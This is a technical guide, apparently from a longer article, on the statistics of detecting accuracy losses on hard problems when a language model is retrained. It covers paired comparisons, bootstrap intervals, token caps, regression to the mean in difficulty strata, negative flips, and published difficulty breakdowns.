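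A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 2.8 times the standard error. With 100 problems, that is a loss of 19 points at k = 1 and 8.4 points at k = 8. With 30 problems and k = 8, it is 15 points, and the test would miss a 12-point loss about 40% of the time. At k = 8, an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point loss requires about 50 problems in the stratum, and the same chance of detecting a 5-point loss requires about 280.

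Spreading a fixed total number of answers over more problems is always better. Eight hundred answers from each model give a standard error of 2.3 points with one answer to each of 800 problems, and 3.0 points with eight answers to each of 100. But hard problems with reliable answer keys are scarce, and an evaluator often can't add more. Extra answers per problem then help until sampling noise is small compared with Var(δ). In the 100-problem example, sampling noise equals Var(δ) at k = 10, where the standard error is 2.8 points, and even unlimited sampling would lower it only to 2.0.

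If more problems are available at a price, the best k can be calculated. Let C be the cost of adding a problem, measured in pairs of answers (one from each model). The most precise result for a given budget comes from

k = √(C × sampling term / Var(δ))

where the sampling term is the 0.4 in the example. This gives about 3 samples if a problem costs as much as one pair of answers, 10 if it costs as much as ten pairs, and 32 if it costs as much as a hundred.

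Sampling more answers per problem is often worthwhile in real comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed over 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of problems. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from sampling one answer. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on software tasks, it was about a sixth. The two sources of noise therefore become equal only with more than 4 answers per problem in the first case and about 36 in the second. On HumanEval, averaging many answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

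An old model and its retrained version should resemble closely related pairs, except where the retraining did harm. If accuracy falls by 12 points on every problem, Var(δ) is zero and sampling can remove all the noise. If it falls by 60 points on a fifth of the problems and stays the same on the rest, the mean loss is still 12 points, but Var(δ) is 0.058. An evaluator who expects abrupt failures should therefore plan for a larger Var(δ) than is usual for two similar models, and collect more problems.

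The 0.4 in the example suits a stratum of mainly partially solvable problems. Wang found that on whole benchmarks, with one answer per problem, the two terms usually add up to about p(1 − p), where p is a model's average accuracy. That sum is at most 0.25, compared with 0.44 in the example. The best estimates of the two terms come from a pilot run on the old model and an earlier version of it, with several answers per problem. The variance of the measured changes includes sampling noise, so the evaluator subtracts the estimated sampling term divided by k to get Var(δ). If the measured changes have a variance of 0.09 at k = 8 and the sampling term is 0.4, Var(δ) is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04.

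The evaluator can omit Var(δ) if they care only about these particular problems, such as a company's own recurring tasks. Thirty problems with eight samples then give a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 5.5. The term is still needed for a claim about hard problems in general.

Some developers accept very small test sets when the tasks are hard, since a model can't solve such tasks by guessing. Wang agrees that a single success on an important unsolved problem would be informative, but argues that the ordinary rules about sample size apply once models solve some of the tasks. Those rules matter even more when measuring a loss, because one failure on a problem that the old model solved half the time is weak evidence that the new model is worse.

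Accuracy in a very small stratum can be unreliable. The top level of the olympiad problems that Gao and colleagues rated has only 16 problems, so each one is worth 6.25 percentage points. At that level, accuracy no longer falls consistently with difficulty, and the ranking of models changes. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved four of the 16 problems and o1-mini solved two, although o1-mini led by 45.4% to 22.5% one level lower. The four broader tiers they used for their main results are a safer basis for comparison.

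### Settings for the run

The two runs should differ only in the change under test:

1. Fix the problems, answer keys and grading program before the first run.
2. Use the same prompt for both models, unless the prompt is the change under test.
3. Use the temperature and other sampling settings that users will get.
4. Give both models the same tools and time limits.
5. Sample fresh answers from the old model instead of copying its published score.
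6. Run the two models over the same period in mixed order, so that a change in the hosting service or the grader affects both.
7. Repeat requests that fail for technical reasons, without looking at the partial answers.
8. Save every answer in full, with its token count and the reason it ended.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove noise. Suppose a model's pass rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that variance. Wang saw a similar shift on a programming benchmark, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from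 the choice of problems at 0.2.

The choice of prompt can reverse a comparison between two models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models with three styles of prompt in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*. With only 150 tokens per answer on GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.3% when told to reason step by step and 88.8% when told to answer first and then verify. A reasoning model of the same size scored 72.3% and 76.7%, so it was 16 points ahead with the first prompt and 12 behind with the second. Such a tight limit exaggerates the effect, but a loss seen with only one prompt is still worth checking with another.

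Grading errors usually make a loss look smaller. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts on olympiad answers matched human judgement 98% of the time, while those of a smaller grading model they trained matched it 86% of the time. If a grader misjudges the same share e of right and wrong answers, it multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e. A 12-point loss would then look like 11.5 points with the first grader and 8.6 with the second. A grader that is worse at reading terse answers can also create a false loss, so a person should check a sample of verdicts for each model.

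### Token caps

A model trained for brevity writes shorter answers than the old one, so a low token cap mostly lowers the old model's score. Hard problems lead to longer answers, so the cap mainly affects scores on the hard stratum, where it can hide a loss. Suppose the old model would solve 60% of the hard problems, but the cap cuts off 30% of its answers, including 30% of the correct ones, so it scores 42%. If the new model finishes every answer and solves 45%, a 15-point loss looks like a 3-point gain.

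Sun, Wang and colleagues tested six reasoning models at caps of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. On GSM8K, the higher cap changed no model's score. On the harder MATH-500, it raised the scores of five of the six:

| Model | MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens | MATH-500 at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 78.6% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 82.0% | 87.6% |
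| Sky-T1 32B | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Sky-T1 is 5.6 points ahead of QwQ at the lower cap but level with it at the higher one, so the whole lead came from the cap. Even 8,192 tokens was too few for some of the models, and the researchers note that those scores could still rise. Low caps may also have affected the olympiad results of Gao and colleagues, who allowed o1-mini 4,096 tokens and most other models 2,048.

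The main comparison should use a cap on answer length that is high enough not to limit the old model. To find one, the evaluator can run the old model on the hard stratum and double the cap until its accuracy stops rising and very few answers reach the cap. Some answers may reach any cap, however high, because the model has started repeating itself.

A second run should use the cap that users will face. The new model may be worse without a tight cap and better with one, as may be true of the models that Xiang and colleagues trained. In that case both results are correct, because the new model has lost some ability but is more useful while the tight cap remains. If the cap just cuts the answer off, the evaluator can get the second result without new sampling by marking every saved answer longer than the deployed cap as wrong. If the system gives the model its limit, or prompts it for a final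 answer near that limit, the evaluator has to run both models again.

Sun, Wang and colleagues stopped the model 25 tokens before the limit, inserted a message that time was up, and let it state an answer. With tight limits, this gave better scores than plain truncation for every dataset and prompt style. But some of the extra correct answers may be guesses, so this method belongs in the main comparison only if the deployed product works the same way.

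### Recording outcomes and token counts

An answer can fail because it is wrong, because the cap cut it off, or because the grader could not find a final answer in it. All three count as failures in the pass rate, but the evaluator should also count them separately, in each stratum and for each model. Here are invented results for a hard stratum of 100 problems with eight answers each:

| Outcome | Old model | New model |
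|---|---|---|
| Correct | 480 | 400 |
| Wrong | 304 | 280 |
| Cut off | 8 | 0 |
| No readable answer | 8 | 120 |

The pass rate falls from 60% to 50%, but the new model gives fewer wrong answers than the old one. Its additional failures are all answers the grader could not parse. If a person reads those 120 answers and finds that 60 are correct, the new model's pass rate rises to 57.5%, and most of the loss was due to formatting. The person should also read the eight answers from the old model that the grader could not parse.

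Token counts also need a separate figure for each stratum. Suppose the old model uses an average of 1,000 tokens on each of 400 easy problems and 12,000 on each of 100 hard ones, or 3,200 per problem overall. One new model averages 400 tokens on easy problems and 11,500 on hard ones, and another averages 950 and 9,300. Both average 2,620 tokens overall, 18% fewer than the old model. But the first shortened its easy answers by 60% and its hard ones by only 4%, while the second shortened them by 5% and 22.5%. The second model is more likely to have lost necessary steps.

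The evaluator should report the median token count along with the mean, since a few extremely long answers can dominate the mean. If the old and new models split text into tokens differently, their token counts aren't comparable, and the evaluator should count characters instead.

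## Telling a real loss from noise

Two batches of answers from the same model will give slightly different scores, so some drop in accuracy on the hard problems may be due to chance. An evaluator can use ordinary statistics to estimate how large a drop could occur by chance, as long as they did not use the scored answers to decide which problems are hard. If they did, the comparison can show a gain even when the new model is worse.

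### The change in each stratum

Miller recommends comparing two models problem by problem instead of comparing their averages. For each problem in a stratum, the evaluator subtracts the old model's pass rate from the new model's. The mean of these differences is the stratum's change, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean.

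Suppose both models give eight answers to each problem in the 500-problem benchmark from the beginning, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 400 easy problems and 30 points on the 100 hard ones:

| | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +4.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 to +6.0 |
| Hard | −12.0 | 3.0 | −17.9 to −6.1 |
| All problems | +0.8 | 1.0 | −1.2 to +2.8 |
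| Hard minus easy | −16.0 | 3.2 | −22.2 to −9.8 |

The interval for the change in average accuracy includes zero, so the average gives no evidence of a change. But the loss on hard problems is much larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Pairing helps because the same problems tend to be difficult for both models. If each model's pass rates on the hard problems have a standard deviation of 35 points, ignoring the pairing raises the standard error from 3.0 to 4.9 points and widens the interval for the hard stratum to between −21.7 and −2.3 points.

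The evaluator can also find the intervals by resampling the problems, a method called the bootstrap:

1. From each stratum, draw as many problems as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of a problem's answers from both models together, and keep related problems together too, such as several rewrites of one original.
3. Compute the change in each stratum and the difference between the hard and easy changes.
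4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where the formula gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is useful when problems come in groups or when the strata depend on random samples. It doesn't compensate for a small stratum. With 30 problems, its interval is about 6% narrower than the one from Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples.

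A published comparison may give only the two scores for each stratum. With one answer per problem, Wang's estimate of the total variance, p(1 − p), gives a rough standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for the difference. For 100 hard problems and an accuracy of 40%, that is 4.9 points, so a reported loss of less than about 10 points could be noise.

To show that a new model is as good as the old one, an evaluator needs a limit on the acceptable loss, chosen before the test, and an interval that rules out a larger loss. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough. With a limit of 5 points, a change of −1 with an interval from −4 to +2 is good evidence that no important loss occurred, but the same change with an interval from −9 to +7 is not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. It also runs the whole analysis on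 two samples from the same model, where the true change is zero. An evaluator can do this with two batches of the old model's answers, and if the analysis finds a loss on hard problems, it is faulty.

### These problems or problems like them

Resampling problems gives an interval for hard problems in general, assuming the test set is a fair sample of them. An evaluator who cares only about the test problems can instead keep them fixed and resample the answers to each one. In the example, this lowers the standard error on the hard stratum from 3.0 to 2.2 points if the true changes in accuracy on individual problems have a standard deviation of 20 points.

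Wang illustrates the difference between the two kinds of interval with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Both always give the same answers to the same questions, so repeating the test would produce the same two-point lead. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse that lead, because the number a model gets right varies by about five from one set to another.

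Some researchers run a benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as their margin of error. This spread reflects only the noise in the answers, and it is an imprecise estimate of that noise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of the variance based on the five overall scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates based on the results for each question.

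### Comparing the hard change with the easy change

A model can lose accuracy on hard problems because it has become worse at everything. To find out whether the hard problems fared worse than the easy ones, the evaluator tests the difference between the two changes. Statisticians call this a test of interaction. If the strata share no problems or groups of related problems, the standard error of the difference is

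√(SE_hard² + SE_easy²)

People often skip this test and argue that the loss is significant on hard problems but not on easy ones, so the change must have harmed hard problems in particular. That does not follow, as two invented comparisons show:

| | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard change | −7 (−13.7 to −0.3) | −6 (−12.9 to +0.9) |
| Easy change | −5 (−10.9 to +0.9) | +4 (+1.1 to +6.9) |
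| Hard minus easy | −2 (−10.9 to +6.9) | −10 (−17.5 to −2.5) |

In comparison A, only the change on hard problems is significant, but the changes on hard and easy problems are nearly equal. The interval for hard problems barely excludes zero and the one for easy problems barely includes it, so the comparison provides no evidence that difficulty matters. In comparison B, there is good evidence that the new model's change in accuracy was worse on hard problems than on easy ones. But the change on hard problems is not itself significant, so the evaluator should collect more data before calling it a loss.

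A developer deciding whether a model is still good enough for hard problems needs the interval for the hard stratum alone. The interaction test helps explain a loss, because a decline across all problems has different likely causes from a decline confined to hard ones.

### Several strata

Each additional stratum tested is another chance for noise to look like a loss. If nothing has changed and the evaluator tests five strata at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The simplest protection is to name the hard stratum as the primary one before running the new model. The evaluator then tests that stratum at the usual 5% level and uses new answers to check any surprising results in the others.

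An evaluator drawing conclusions from every stratum has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so each of five strata is tested at 1% and its interval extends 2.58 standard errors to either side. In the example, the loss on hard problems would still be clearly significant, with an interval from −19.7 to −4.3. With dozens of groups, evaluators often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

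Choosing the worst stratum after seeing the results has the same effect as running many tests. If none of five strata has changed and each measured change has a standard error of 3 points, the worst will show a loss of 3.5 points on average, and its ordinary confidence interval will be misleading. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied the opposite case, reporting the better of two systems. When the two were nearly equal, bootstrap intervals for the winner contained the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should.

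The number of tests also grows when a developer compares several checkpoints with the old model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of language models. It uses a single statistical model that treats the questions as random and gives Miller's results when only two language models are compared. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six language models, which form 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. He concludes that claims about which model is better need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

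The evaluator can fit a line to the change in accuracy against difficulty and test its slope, instead of testing each stratum. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) takes a similar approach on a graduate economics exam. It adds a red herring to some versions of each task and tests whether the harm varies with a difficulty rating that the model gave beforehand. Below the very hardest tasks, however, the ratings barely tracked how often the models succeeded, and a poor measure of difficulty can hide a real trend. A straight line also fits badly if accuracy holds steady and then collapses on the longest problems, as might happen after training for brevity.

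### When the same answers set the grade and the score

The most damaging mistake in a stratified comparison is to use the same answers from the old model both to group problems by difficulty and to compute its score. Regression to the mean can then make a loss on hard problems look like a gain.

In this example, the old model has a true pass rate of 50% on every problem, and a problem counts as hard if at most two of the model's eight sampled answers are correct. By chance, 14.5% of the problems qualify, and their average measured pass rate is 21.6%. The table shows the apparent change in each group both when the new model is as good as the old one and when its true pass rate has fallen to 35% on every problem.

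| Old model's correct answers | Share of problems | Old model's measured score | Apparent change, no real change | Apparent change, real fall to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 of 8 ("hard") | 14.5% | 21.6% | +28.4 | +13.4 |
| 3–5 of 8 | 71.1% | 50.0% | 0 | −15.0 |
| 6–8 of 8 ("easy") | 14.5% | 78.4% | −28.4 | −43.4 |

An unchanged model appears to gain 28 points on the hard problems. A model that has lost 15 points on every problem appears to gain 13 there. The easy group has the opposite error, so the evaluator might conclude that the new model has improved on hard problems and declined on easy ones, when it has become worse at all of them.

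Grouping the problems by the new model's scored answers reverses the error, so an unchanged model appears to lose 28 points on the hard problems.

These figures are extreme because every problem has the same true pass rate, so luck alone determines each problem's grade. If true pass rates were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the problems solved at most twice in eight attempts would have a measured average of 12.5% and a true average of 20%. An unchanged model would appear to gain 7.5 points when retested, and a real loss of 7.5 points would be hidden. Grouping problems by 32 attempts each, with the boundary still at 25%, would reduce the error to 2.2 points.

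Scoring a fresh batch of the old model's answers removes the error. In the example where every true pass rate is 50%, the second batch averages 50% in all three groups, so comparing the new model with that batch gives the correct change whether or not the new model is worse. The fresh batch can also show that the difficulty grades are useless. If the old model's score on the hard group rises from 21.6% to 50%, the problems in that group weren't actually hard.

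An evaluator who can't afford an extra batch can split the old model's answers:

1. Divide the old model's answers to each problem at random into halves A and B.
2. Group the problems by half A, and compare half B with the new model's answers in each group.
3. Group the problems by half B, and compare half A with the new model's answers.
4. Average the two results for each group.
5. To find the interval, resample whole problems and repeat steps 2 to 4 each time.

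Every answer then contributes to the score, but never in a group it helped define. The grades are noisier because each is based on half as many answers, so some problems will be in the wrong group. These errors make the groups more alike but don't create a false gain or loss.

Grading difficulty with earlier runs or other models also keeps the grade separate from the score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty from calibration runs before dividing the questions into strata. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, keeps only the 1,696 questions out of 2,665 that at least one of seven models answered wrongly. Selecting questions this way can put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage. On the full set, the seven averaged 73.2% and an outside model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 72.0%. On the selected questions,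 the seven averaged 57.9% and the outside model scored 59.0%, so it went from about one point behind to about one point ahead. The effect is small because each of the seven had little influence on the selection.

### Apparent losses in SkillsBench

SkillsBench, a benchmark for coding agents, tests agents on the same tasks with and without *skills*, which are folders of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Skills raise the average pass rate, but in the benchmark's own results the pass rate fell on 13 of 87 tasks. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) used 7,554 public runs to examine whether such losses are real. The runs gave 1,421 pairings of an agent setup with a task, each with at most three runs with skills and three without.

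In 169 pairings, the score was lower with skills than without. To see how many of these losses were likely to be noise, Zhang and Long repeatedly set aside one run with skills and one without from each pairing that had enough runs. They used the remaining runs to pick the pairings with an apparent loss, then measured the loss in those pairings again on the runs set aside. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, with an interval from 2.7 to 16.8.

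Most, but not all, of the apparent loss therefore disappeared on new runs. Zhang and Long warn against reading 9.9/56.2 as the share of the harm that was real. Some of the selected pairings had a real loss, while others had bad luck or even a real gain, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. On the runs set aside, 26% of the selected pairings showed a loss and 18% showed a gain.

They also selected pairings that looked easy because they scored at least 80% without skills. On the runs used for selection, these pairings' scores appeared to fall by 16.1 points with skills. On the runs set aside, the drop was 0.5 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. The 16.1-point drop is a real-data example of the false loss on easy problems shown in the worked example.

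Zhang and Long then pooled all pairings of each task and tested 83 tasks, correcting for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Skills significantly helped on 26 tasks and significantly harmed none. One task, which involves clustering features in images of Mars, shows why the correction matters. Skills raised its score by 38.1 points in the first of two sets of runs and lowered it by 28.2 points in the second. The drop had an uncorrected p-value of 0.029, but among dozens of tasks, a p-value that low is likely to occur somewhere by chance.

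Finding no significant losses is weak evidence that skills are harmless, because the tests could detect only large losses. Zhang and Long estimate that with three runs per condition and 18 agent setups, a task's true loss would have to exceed about 24 points to be detected 80% of the time. With ten runs, the threshold would be about 13 points.

The same error can make a useless remedy look effective. Zhang and Long tested a rule that loads skills only when the agent scores below 80% without them. When they replayed the recorded runs, the rule appeared to raise the average by 2.9 points. The apparent gain was even larger, 4.5 points, when they randomly shuffled which runs were labelled as having skills, which removes any real effect. On runs not used in the decision, the gain was 0.1 points. For the same reason, a developer who plans to send some problems back to the old model should test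 the plan on new answers.

### Reliable change on single problems

A stratum's average can stay level while the new model gains some problems and loses others. To find the individual changes, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index is

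(new pass rate − old pass rate) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how consistently the test measures the pass rates. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points. By his index, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, so the small average gain was the net result of much larger gains and losses.

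The threshold is too low for questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Cacioli uses a single value of S for all questions, and more than half of them have a pass rate at or near 0 or 100%, where there is little sampling noise. These questions lower S to 0.085 for the Llama pair, which puts the threshold at 0.167, so a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a question's pass rate stays at 50%, the number of correct answers will differ by at least two between two batches of ten about half the time. The threshold for that question should be about 0.44, which means a difference of five answers.

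Most of Qwen's changes were too large to be noise. On half of the questions classed as changed, accuracy moved by at least 90 percentage points, which almost never happens by chance. The Llama result is harder to judge because its changes were smaller and the paper gives two inconsistent counts of changed questions, 426 and 591.

To check the counts, Cacioli randomly permuted the version labels and found that Qwen's 254 losses were within the range this produces. But the upper limit of that range, 299, is about what one would get by randomly reversing the direction of the 560 changes. Such a test can show whether gains outnumber losses, but it can't show whether the losses are noise. Comparing two batches of the old model's answers would be a better check, because it would show how many gains and losses appear when the model hasn't changed.

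The breakdown by difficulty can't show which questions the Llama update harmed. Cacioli grouped questions by the old model's scored answers. Among questions with low pass rates, 163 improved and none got worse, while among those with high pass rates, 105 got worse and none improved. Regression to the mean produces this pattern, and he acknowledges that it explains the direction of change at both extremes. He also removed questions that both versions always failed or always solved, so a question the old model always failed stayed in the analysis only if the new one solved it at least once. This inflates the share of improvements.

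His breakdown by subject avoids this problem because a question's subject doesn't depend on anyone's answers. Llama 3.1 lost more physics questions than it gained, but improved on balance in law, psychology and economics. Qwen3 did worse in law and better in the other three.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a problem that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. With one answer per problem, the change in the number of problems solved equals the positive flips minus the negative ones.

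Published negative flip rates use one of two denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rate for image classifiers as a share of all test examples. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition for language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of problems the old model got right. If the old model solves 40 of 100 hard problems and the new model fails 20 of those, the rate is 20% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

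Dividing the number of problems that the old model solved and the new one fails by all problems makes a hard stratum look safer, because the old model solved fewer problems there to begin with. Dividing by only the problems the old model solved gives the risk to a user who relies on something that works today. The evaluator should report both denominators with the number of losses, so that readers can compute either rate.

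Flips also occur when nothing has changed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem and answers each one twice, 25% of the problems will go from right to wrong, and another 25% from wrong to right. In general, an unchanged problem with pass rate p produces a negative flip with probability p(1 − p). The following table gives the expected rates for a hard stratum where every problem has an old pass rate of 40%:

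| New pass rate | Negative flips, share of all problems | Negative flips, share of problems the old model solved | Positive flips, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unchanged) | 24.0% | 60% | 24.0% |
| 28% | 28.8% | 72% | 16.8% |

When accuracy falls by 12 points, the negative flip rate rises by less than 5 points as a share of all problems. The rate is therefore less sensitive to a loss than the change in accuracy is. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline, which you can get by comparing two batches of the old model's answers.

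Flips can occur even when answers aren't randomly sampled. Yan and colleagues trained two copies of the same image classifier from different starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but only one was right on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%. To judge this rate, they divide it by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. The ratio for these classifiers is about 31%, because both tend to fail on the same images. The ratio measures how much the errors overlap and can't replace a test for a loss. It is 100% in both rows of the table above.

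Using one answer per question at temperature zero makes flips repeatable but misses many changes. Cacioli compared such answers with his index for the Llama pair. The index classed 425 questions as changed, but 42% of them showed no flip. It also classed as unchanged 25% of the 329 questions that did flip. The index's threshold is too low, which affects both percentages, but a question whose pass rate falls from 90% to 60% could well keep the same most likely answer and so show no flip.

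If evaluators could predict flips, they could concentrate their sampling on the problems at risk. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them on six benchmarks with six updates of open models, using one temperature-zero answer from each version. They first tested whether flips were the problems on which the old model had been least confident. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence ranked flips above other problems with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five updates between comparable models. On HumanEval, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, not much better than guessing.

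Sheng and Lu then added other signals to the new model's confidence, such as the difference between the probabilities the two versions gave the same answer. No signal was best in every case. The new model's confidence was usually enough for multiple-choice questions and grade-school mathematics, while comparing the versions helped most often on code and harder mathematics. The code results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval. They also excluded answers that reached the token cap, so their results don't cover losses caused by running out of tokens.

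For now, predicting flips can't replace testing the new model on hard problems. A model can start failing code problems that it used to answer correctly and confidently, and an evaluator who tested only the low-confidence ones would miss those losses.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A score can't fall on a problem the old model never solves (the floor) or rise on one it always solves (the ceiling). In Zhang and Long's data, 823 of the 1,421 pairings had a score of zero without skills, so 58% could not have got worse. The 169 losses are 12% of all pairings but 28% of the 598 where a loss was possible. The share of pairings at each limit also depends on how strong the model is. The later set of runs used stronger models, and more of its pairings were at the ceiling without skills (20.5%, against 13.6% in the earlier set). It also had a larger share of losses and a smaller average gain. The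 ceiling alone could therefore make skills seem more harmful to stronger models.

The evaluator should report how many problems in each stratum are at the floor (never solved) or the ceiling (always solved). If the old model scores 10% on a hard stratum, the score can't fall by more than 10 points, even if the new model fails every problem. If most of the stratum is at the floor, a small measured change is weak evidence of how much the model's ability changed, and the evaluator needs problems that the old model solves some of the time.

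One check is to drop the problems at the floor and repeat the analysis. *Wrong and More Confident* includes a check of this kind, which leaves out tasks that a model rarely solved without the red herring, though its author notes that such tasks are ordinary on hard material and not a defect in the data. Regression to the mean can also distort this check. If the answers used to choose which problems stay also count towards the old score, problems that the old model failed by bad luck drop out and those it solved by good luck remain. The old score is then too high, and the new model appears to have lost accuracy. A separate batch of the old model's answers should be used to choose which problems to drop.

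Floors and ceilings also affect the interaction test. In the one-parameter item response model, if the new model's ability is lower by 0.5 on every problem, a pass rate of 95% on an easy problem falls to 92%, a loss of 3 points, while a pass rate of 40% on a hard problem falls to 29%, a loss of 11. The test would correctly show that accuracy fell further on the hard problem, but the drop in ability was the same for both. The easy problem's pass rate fell less because it was already near 100%.

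A release decision usually depends on the loss in percentage points, because that shows how many more failures users will see. To explain the loss, an evaluator can repeat the interaction test on the item response scale, where a pass rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), or fit the item response model directly if some pass rates are 0 or 100%. If the difference between strata disappears on this scale, a general decline is enough to explain the difference in points. No such change of scale can remove the difference when accuracy has truly risen on easy problems and fallen on hard ones.

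## What published difficulty breakdowns have found

In published breakdowns, training sometimes lowers a model's accuracy on hard problems, sometimes raises it, and sometimes barely changes it. Several of these results depend on which problems are used and which earlier model is the comparison. The clearest loss after training for brevity is in L1, a small model trained to reason for a requested length, but it appears only when L1 is compared with the model its developers started from.

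### Training on one difficulty level

The five copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on one difficulty level each have counterparts made from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers scored every copy on the training problems of all five levels. In a second experiment, they scored differently chosen checkpoints on a balanced test with equal numbers of problems from each level. These are the results for the 7B copies:

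| Trained on | Average, training problems | Level 5, training problems | Level 5, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 78.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 79.6% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 79.8% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 80.1% | 64.0% | 52.5% |
| Original model | 77.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% |

The copy trained on level 1 and the copy trained on level 5 have averages only 1.5 points apart, but their scores on level 5 are 12 points apart. The 12-point gap exaggerates the difference in ability, because the copy trained on level 5 was answering problems it had trained on. On the balanced test, the same two kinds of training gave 50.0% and 52.5%, respectively.

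Every score on the training problems is a multiple of half a point, which suggests 200 problems per level with one answer to each. Scores on the balanced test are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level. If so, the difference between 50.0% and 52.5% is a single problem.

The 3B copy trained on level 3 lost 3.5 points on level 5, which would mean 80 problems solved instead of 87. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of that change is about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 10 to a gain of 3. Four of the five 3B copies lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points on level 5. This may not be a real pattern, because all five comparisons use the same run of the original model, and a slightly lucky run would make every copy look worse. None of the 7B copies scored below their original on level 5.

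The level-3 model's large gain on level 5 of the balanced test is also doubtful, both because of how the researchers chose the checkpoint and because the original model's score is suspiciously low. The original solved 22.5% of the level-5 problems in the balanced test and 43.5% of those in the training set, a gap of nearly three standard errors. The 7B original scored 50.0% and 52.0% on the same two sets. The sets may differ in a way that matters only to the smaller model, or the run may have used different settings. Either way, the low starting score makes every copy look improved.

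Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the difficulty levels from a written rubric, with level 1 for direct use of a basic rule and level 5 for reasoning from first principles. The tested models' answers didn't affect the levels, so regression to the mean can't explain the results. Both original models became less accurate at every step from level 1 to level 5.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test but grouped problems by familiarity instead of difficulty. They trained each model on 2,000 mathematics problems that resembled one another, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less like the training set. From the most to the least similar set, the 7B model's accuracy changed by +7.25, +6.5, +5.0, +1.25 and −2.5 points. Its average accuracy rose by 3.5 points even though its accuracy on the least similar set fell. The 3B model's change went from +2.25 points on the most similar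 set to −3.75 on the least similar. With 80 problems per set, either loss could be due to chance, but the steady decline across sets in both models is harder to attribute to chance. Hard problems are often unusual, so an evaluator who finds a loss on a hard stratum should check whether unfamiliar problems account for it.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, with no length penalty. They grouped problems by the original model's pass rate, measured over 256 answers per problem. Answers stayed about as long after training as before.

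On the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. The researchers give these changes for four of their six groups:

| Old model's correct answers out of 256 | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 |
| 1–4 | +0.6 |
| 17–64 | +24.7 |
| 65–128 | +36.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came on problems that the original model already solved fairly often. Some of the gain may be due to prompting, because the trained 1.5B model ran with a different prompt from the original model.

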